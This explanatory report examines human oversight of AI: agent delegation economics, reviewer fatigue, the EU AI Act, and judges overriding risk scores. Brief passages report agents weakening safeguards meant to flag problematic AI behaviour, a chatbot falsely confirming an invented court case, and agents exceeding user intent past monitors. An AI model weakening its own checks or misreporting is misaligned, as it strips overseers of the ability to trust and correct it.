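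The objection is that the displayed number is false, and some people will use it as a real probability. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk is above 10%. With γ = 0.61, the system would show a 15% risk as 6.5%, and the doctor, applying the threshold correctly, would not treat the patient. The correction therefore harms the users who handle probabilities well. It also assumes one γ for everyone, although people differ, and anyone who compared the displayed numbers with outcomes would find the system badly calibrated. Fregosi and colleagues add that people follow wrong answers stated with high confidence, and exaggerating high probabilities would encourage this.

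The objection is stronger for decisions with serious consequences, because the benefit is still unproven and there are honest ways to influence how people use a number. For example, a display could show the true 15% next to the 10% threshold and label the risk as above it. This would point the doctor to the right action without misstating the patient's risk.

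## Delegating work tasks to AI agents: time saved and errors missed

The participants in those experiments judged one answer at a time, but an AI agent takes on a whole task and may search files, write code, run it and correct it before anyone looks at the result. If the work is right, the person saves most of the time the task would have taken. If it is wrong and they notice, they lose the time they spent checking. If they don't notice, the loss can be far larger.

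### How often agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks the company's researchers give them. The table shows the share completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Type of task | Period in 2026 | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
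| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March / October | 23% / 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March / October | 13% / 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August – 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 1 August – 18 October | 25% |

These rates depend on how OpenAI defined success. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, the company says it used an AI agent to classify outcomes and excluded those that were uncertain. The task lengths are also estimates. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so some details may have changed.

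Leaving out unclear cases can make a reported success rate misleading. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 37 clearly succeed, 43 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The published rate would be 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Mistakes by an AI judge can also distort the rate. If the judge classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, a measured rate of 79% corresponds to a true rate of about 86%, and a measured rate of 25% to about 19%.

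OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the doubling since March may not be entirely due to better agents. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 22% to 46% with no change in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the agents' improvement, because OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

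An agent that cannot finish a task alone may still finish it with help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Intervening saves some tasks that would otherwise fail, but it takes up the researcher's time.

AI agents generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, uses this to define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It is useful for comparing models, but it does not show which tasks are worth delegating, because that depends on the consequences of failure.

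### When delegation saves time

Suppose a researcher could do a task in H hours. Checking an agent's work takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The researcher misses a share m of the failures, and each one missed costs L hours later. When they catch a failure, they do the task themselves. The expected cost of delegating is then

c + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL]

The table assumes a three-hour task, a half-hour check and a researcher who misses 20% of failures. OpenAI's rates for the two specific kinds of work cover tasks of any length, but the table applies them to a three-hour task. The last column also assumes that the researcher never rejects correct work.

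| Success rate | Expected cost if a miss costs 5 hours | Time saved | Time saved if a miss costs 50 hours | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours | −0.1 hours | 5% |
| 46% | 2.3 hours | 0.7 hours | −4.2 hours | 19% |
| 25% | 3.05 hours | −0.05 hours | −6.8 hours | 38% |

When a miss costs five hours, delegation can be worthwhile even if the agent fails more often than it succeeds, because a caught failure costs only the half-hour check on top of the original work. Setting the expected cost equal to H gives the lowest success rate at which delegation saves time:

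p > 1 − (H − c) / [(1 − m)H + mL]

This is about 26% if a missed failure wastes 5 hours and 80% if it wastes 50. The tasks with the highest success rate are therefore not always the best to delegate. A missed problem in a training run could waste weeks of expensive computing, whereas a bug in other code might show up the first time somebody runs it.

A single average success rate can also lead to the wrong choice. If a missed error sets a researcher back 20 hours, the agent needs a success rate of at least 61% for delegation to be worthwhile. The agent's rates are 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other code, so a researcher who used the 52% average would delegate neither. With the separate rates, the researcher would delegate the monitoring, saving about 1.2 hours each time, and write the other code themselves.

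The formula also shows when a check is worth the time it takes. Without checking, every failure costs L, so checking pays only if

(1 − p)(1 − m)(L − H) > c

The left side is the chance of catching a failure multiplied by the time saved by catching it. At a 79% success rate, if a missed failure wastes 5 hours, a check saves about 0.3 hours on average but takes 0.5, so the researcher is better off skipping it. If a missed failure wastes 50 hours, the same check saves almost 8. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, a half-hour check is worthwhile only if a missed failure wastes more than about 65 hours. People who check less as agents improve may therefore be acting sensibly, provided they know how often the agent fails and how much time a failure would waste.

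This calculation omits the price of running the agent and the limit on a person's attention. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. And if each check takes a person half an hour, 16 checks fill an eight-hour day. A similar limit on human attention left Waymo's cars waiting for answers during the blackout.

That limit is becoming more important as people run more agents at once. At OpenAI, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had delegated at least one task of more than eight hours had grown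 nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

### What productivity studies measure

OpenAI's success rates don't show how much time its researchers saved, because nobody did comparable tasks without agents. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), makes such a comparison among 5,172 customer-support workers, whose company gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies. Workers with the AI resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers became both faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed but lost a little quality. Measuring only speed would have missed that loss. Because the workers still decided what to send, the AI was assisting them rather than doing delegated work.

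METR tested more demanding work in a 2025 randomised trial, in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say how useful agents are to them. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents, which shows how much researchers value agents but not how much time the agents save.

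METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that the slowdown had probably become a speedup. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the work AI helped with most. Both trials mainly measured time, and agents have improved a great deal since.

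A newer METR assessment looked at research results instead. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic was improving its results on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, the assessment had no comparison group, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

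The Remote Labor Index measures the quality of AI agents' work but not their speed. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, but that figure is a poor guide to how today's much more capable agents would do. However high the score, a client would still need to check which results were good enough, and the index does not measure how long that takes.

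### How people check an agent's work

Many agents ask permission before certain actions, such as running a command that could delete files. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. This rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, users who reject 7% of requests at random will stop about 7% of the dangerous ones, while careful users could stop all of them and still approve 93% of requests.

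*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. This resembles the alert fatigue that sepsis warnings can cause. One sign would be that a reviewer spends no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones.

A more direct test is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer misses, which gives an estimate of m in the cost formula. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 planted errors, their miss rate is probably between 11% and 33%. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and someone has to make sure none of them remain in the finished work. Mitchell and colleagues caution that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results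 to judge employees' performance.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines the shortcuts that developers using software agents rely on when they cannot inspect everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time but can fail. In 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests for 38% of a set of real software tasks, yet none of the solutions that people then reviewed by hand was ready to use as is. The tests checked whether the code worked, while the reviewers also looked for other faults.

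A missed error can also do more harm over time, as more work comes to depend on it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI. It revised another 14 manuscripts the same day, and the quick correction limited the harm.

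### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents that cite court cases invented by a language model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a brief with six such citations, which the lawyers did not know were false. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem widely known in 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and it answered that it was. This check was not independent, because the answer came from the same system that had made the error. Searching a legal database for the case would have exposed the error within minutes.

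By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. Some came from people representing themselves. The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The cases show that well-publicised penalties had not stopped people from filing unchecked citations.

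In the cost formula, c is small here and L is large, since a false citation can lead to a fine, damage a client's case and harm a lawyer's reputation. A lawyer who needs two minutes to look up a citation, and who would lose 50 hours to a false one, should check it whenever the chance that it is false is above about one in 1,500. Skipping the check at those odds is overreliance. The users had a safer option and did not take it, as in the experiments with wrong advice about films.

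### Loss of skill

People who delegate most of their work to AI may become worse at doing it, and therefore at checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this could reinforce itself, because less skilled people are less able to judge when to rely on the AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, so they learned less for little or no gain in time. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may have come from differences between the people rather than how they used it.

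There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already had. The fall in detection among doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies suggests such a loss, but other changes may have contributed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That suggests less mental effort during the task, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of ability.

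Agents may also reduce how much people learn from one another. OpenAI's September report describes falling traffic in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Attendance has declined at several teams' sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This saves the experts' time, but fewer people may learn to fix the systems themselves.

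Loss of skill can make delegation look better than it is. Suppose a task that once took a researcher 3 hours now takes them 4 because they have lost skill. At a 46% success rate, with the other numbers as in the table, the expected time when delegating rises from 2.3 to 2.8 hours because the researcher takes longer to fix the agent's failures. Yet the apparent saving also rises, from 0.7 to 1.2 hours, because it is measured against the researcher's slower pace. A company that measured only time saved would mistake the loss of skill for an improvement.

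### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with agents, summed up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but must still handle the unusual failures, which require the most skill.

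They think agents make this worse than earlier software did. Someone using a search engine judges a result before acting on it, while someone overseeing an agent has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out, often faster than they can read. They must also judge whether each step is safe while pursuing their own goal. Under that load, people tend to fall back on quick judgments.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not observed one. Tired users approve work that is easy to skim and sounds confident, so if a developer trains agents to do what users approve of, training favours agents that produce such work, and later errors become harder to spot. The rest of their case is better supported, but much of the evidence comes from self-reports and from research on other kinds of automation, and it does not show how fast people's oversight of agents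 declines.

Their proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, and making sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. In the earlier example with a 46% success rate, doing one task in ten unaided would add only about four minutes per task on average. That would be little time to spend on keeping the skill, but nobody yet knows whether one task in ten is enough.

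Critics can reply that oversight should be judged by how many errors get through, not by how attentive people are. If agents fail less often and software catches many of their failures, people have less to inspect. For example, if the success rate rose from 46% to 90% while less attentive reviewers missed 40% of failures instead of 20%, the number of missed failures per 100 tasks would still fall from about 11 to 4. OpenAI's rising success rates give this reply only limited support, because the rise could reflect better agents, changes in what researchers delegate, or both.

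This reply is convincing if the amount of work and its stakes stay fixed, but people give better agents more tasks and more important ones. If the same improvement led people to delegate five times as many tasks, the number of missed failures would rise from 11 to 20. An agent's reliability may also become harder to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities agents need for AI research are getting harder to measure. People who have stopped checking an agent's work because it seems reliable have the greatest need for a good estimate of its failure rate.

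Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary and include automatic checks among their remedies, but they doubt that tools will be enough, because software can't fix exhaustion or a reviewer's lack of expertise. They also cite research in which training models to reason better made them more likely to misuse software tools or call ones that don't exist. That is a warning about those particular errors, but it does not show that agents are becoming less reliable overall.

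How much automatic checks can replace human attention depends on the task. In mathematics, software can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so people only need to confirm that it proves the theorem they wanted. Most work can't be checked this completely. As an alternative to permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic has built a system in which a second model blocks actions that look risky. In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. People approve 93% of permission requests, but we can't tell from that rate alone whether they miss more of these actions than the system does.

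Automatic and human checks work best together if they miss different errors. If software catches 80% of failures and a person independently catches 80% of the rest, 4% get through. At a 46% success rate, if each missed failure loses 50 hours, adding the human check reduces the expected loss from delegating a three-hour task from 4.2 hours to 0.1. If both checks miss the same errors, the second adds much less.

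The agent must also be unable to alter the checks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A reviewer who relied on those safeguards would have had less protection than they thought, and would have taken a low number of warnings as a good sign.

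## The European Union's rule on human oversight and the evidence on whether oversight works

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. In most of the earlier cases, a hospital, a company or an individual decided how closely people should check an AI's output. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first is through a list of sensitive uses, called Annex III, which includes uses in education, law enforcement and public services. The second covers products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, and their safety components. A program that detects skin cancer would probably be high-risk in the second way.

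The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a company sells a credit-scoring program to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

### What the law requires

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stop the system safely.

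Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system (automation bias). The Act uses the term broadly enough to include over-reliance by people who have no evidence other than the system's output.

The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds little if two faces look so alike that both people would confirm a false match.

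The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life, and requires the provider to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to also describe any known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

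The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If an Annex III system makes decisions about people or helps make them, the deployer must tell those people.

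### No mention of confidence

None of these four articles mentions confidence, uncertainty or calibration. They don't require a system to state probabilities, or require the probabilities it states to match how often the event happens. Suppose a provider declares an AUROC of 0.85 for a system that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a bank could be badly wrong to assume that one in ten applicants given a 10% risk will default.

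Two provisions might still support a demand for calibration. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output, and a bank can't interpret a 10% risk without knowing how often such applicants default. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, not just its share of right answers. A system designed to estimate risks performs that task badly if its estimates are far too high.

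That is only one possible reading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no case law, guidelines or adopted standards that clarify what level of accuracy is appropriate. They also argue that the answer can't be purely technical. Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that never detected it could be nearly as accurate. Choosing a better measure means deciding how to weigh needless examinations against missed cancers. The Act requires the provider to list and justify its metrics in its technical documentation but does not prescribe specific ones.

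### Standards, guidance and dates

The Act leaves such details to technical standards. Following them is voluntary, but authorities presume that a system complies with the law if it meets a standard that the EU has officially listed. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to finish the standards by 31 August 2025, but they missed the deadline.

A draft standard on human oversight appeared in August 2026, and public consultation ended on 7 October. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the draft's contents in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). They include clauses on how quickly overseers must react, what happens if they are overloaded, and testing for automation bias. Testing for this bias could fill a gap in the Act. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether it is enough to require awareness of automation bias instead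 of regulating the risk directly. None of the draft's headings mentions the opposite error, underreliance. The accuracy standard is further behind, with a project start date of 4 August 2026 according to DIN.

Official guidance is incomplete too. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. The draft covers only classification, and guidance on the duties for these systems will follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but it refers to the 2024 text of the Act.

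The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that one aim of the delay was to have standards and guidelines ready before the duties apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* give the new dates.

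| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance due by 2 August 2030 |

Most other systems on the market before the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without meeting the new requirements.

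### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, already applies to some of these systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

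The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by having an employee approve every automated result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would meet their payment obligations and supplied this score to lenders. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

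The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, applicants would have had no protection from the agency that produced the score, and the bank could not have explained how the agency calculated it.

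The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it. If a score is calibrated and the lender's staff know nothing more about an applicant, following the score every time is the best they can do, but doing so makes the score count as the decision. Overriding some scores at random would reduce their reliance on the score but wouldn't help anyone.

### Judges who override a risk score

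The AI Act assumes that people with enough training, information and authority can correct a system's mistakes. US judges who decide whether to release arrested people before trial have all three, and many also see an algorithm's risk score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm. They used decisions from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The city's algorithm gave each defendant a risk score for misconduct before trial and a release recommendation that the judge could override.

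The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and the algorithm would have released a different 80, the algorithm's group includes people the judge detained, whose conduct is unknown. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges who had received similar cases more or less by chance but had released different shares of defendants. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges could not look better simply by detaining more people.

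Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it. Most judges would have done as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

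Most of these judges gave the algorithm too little weight, while Article 14 mentions only the danger of giving it too much. Warning them about automation bias might have led to more overrides and worse decisions. But removing the power to override would also have taken it from the judges who used it well. A court could try to give more discretion to judges with good records, but it would need many past decisions to tell skill from luck. The study covers only one city and one algorithm.

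*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested whether showing judges a risk score affects their decisions or the later behaviour of the people arrested. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss court or be arrested again. In 1,891 cases, the case number determined whether the judge saw the score. Seeing it had little overall effect on either outcome. There was weak evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky.

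*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the same trial to study decisions to require cash bail. The score's recommendations did not make these decisions more accurate, and following the recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

The Wisconsin analysis and the study by Angelova and colleagues tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin analysis tested the actual recommendations, including the risk level at which the algorithm recommended cash bail. A score can rank people well and still lead to poor recommendations if the threshold is wrong. The places, algorithms and judges also differed, so neither study shows that judges in general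 are better or worse than algorithms.

Recommendations can also change a judge's incentives. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not. One explanation is that a lenient recommendation protects the judge from blame if a released person commits a crime. If so, the judges became more lenient because their own risk had fallen, without learning anything new about the defendant.

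### A discriminatory AI and its overseers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. These participants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out both.

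The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to make 12 choices each between pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Everyone with an AI could see how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant. The researchers also warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This group therefore had an explanation, a warning and full power to override the AI, which are central to what Article 14 calls for.

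The overseers were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and overseers who can override the AI can also reject its fair recommendations.

In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, when picking one of the two applicants at random would have matched it about half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024) describes the participants as having largely ignored the advice. They often overrode it, but not especially when it was discriminatory, so frequent overrides do not prove that an employer's oversight is effective.

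The applicants were doing sums and repaying small amounts of money, so the results may not carry over exactly to real careers and loans. The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. When fairness and their company's interests conflicted, participants put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

### Equal calibration, unequal errors

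A calibrated score that treats everyone with the same risk alike can still produce unequal error rates between groups. Suppose a court detains anyone with at least a 50% risk of being arrested again. The court's score gives each person either 60% or 20%, and it is calibrated in each of two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Given a 60% risk and detained | 75 | 25 |
| Given a 20% risk and released | 25 | 75 |
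| Would be arrested again if released | 50 | 30 |
| Detained, among those who would not be arrested again | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Released, among those who would be arrested again | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to be detained as a harmless person in Group B, although the score means the same thing in both groups. The groups have different base rates, and the false positive rate depends on them:

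false positive rate = base-rate odds × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of detained people who would be arrested again, and it is 60% in both groups. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 60% for Group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 14% for Group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity unless nobody is wrongly detained.

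This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not. Those figures are compatible with the developer's reply that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

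An overseer can't resolve the conflict just by being careful. To lower Group A's false positive rate to 14% without new information, the overseer would have to release about 57 of the 75 people given a 60% risk, and about 34 of those released would be arrested again. The court would also be treating people with the same risk differently because of their group. An overseer who sees one case at a time may never notice the problem, because everyone with a 60% risk looks the same. Only comparing outcomes across groups reveals it, so the group performance figures mentioned in Article 13 are important.

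Overseers can reduce wrongful detentions if they know something the score leaves out. Suppose other facts show that 40 of the 75 people in Group A have a 90% risk and the other 35 have a risk of about 26%. Detaining only the 40 cuts the false positive rate from 60% to 8% but raises the number of released people who would be arrested again from 5 to 14. A court can also reduce the harm of a false positive by responding to a high score with supervision or court date reminders instead of jail.

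Someone also needs to check what the score predicts. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score calibrated for arrests overstates that group's risk of committing crimes. Comparing the score with arrest records would not reveal the error.

### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, as Article 22 does, while others emphasise people's discretion to override the algorithm or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by giving false reassurance. A government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person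 who makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

Green would shift the burden of proof to public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. Walter (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the AI Act, recommending human oversight only where it is proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

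The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports Green's first argument, as does the finding that radiologists accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms. The bail studies support it only in part, because a minority of judges improved on the algorithm and the Wisconsin judge did better than the recommendations. The concern may grow if AI agents wear down the people who oversee them, as some researchers argue.

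Article 14 of the AI Act partly addresses the criticism that human oversight gives false reassurance. It says oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data, risk management and accuracy. A provider therefore can't make up for an inaccurate system just by adding an overseer. But this safeguard depends on how strict the accuracy requirement is, and nobody has yet settled what level of accuracy is appropriate.

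Defenders of oversight can also reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. People affected by a decision need someone who can hear their objections and change the result. Suppose a credit agency has mixed up the records of 10 people among 10,000. Correcting these errors would change the system's accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice in most tests, but it could decide whether those 10 people get a home loan. They may also be the only ones who know their records are wrong.

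Human oversight is also defended because it makes someone responsible for the decision. A judge can be required to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision. An appeal is useless if nobody has the authority to change a score's result. This argument is weaker when the overseer has little control. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they could barely influence. Albright's findings suggest the opposite danger too, that a recommendation may let judges avoid responsibility for decisions they did control.

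The defence is strongest for reviews that the affected person requests. That person can supply new information, which an overseer needs to improve on a good score, and reviewing only on request leaves more time for each case. An employee who approves every result may not improve accuracy or give people a real chance to object. The reviewer also needs some independence, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

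An organisation can check whether such reviews are more than a formality by recording how often they change a decision. If reviewers uphold every one of 300 contested decisions, the true reversal rate is probably below 1%. Either the system is almost never wrong about the people who complain, or the reviewers aren't really reconsidering the decisions. An outside expert could find out which is true by re-examining a random sample of the 300 without seeing the original result.
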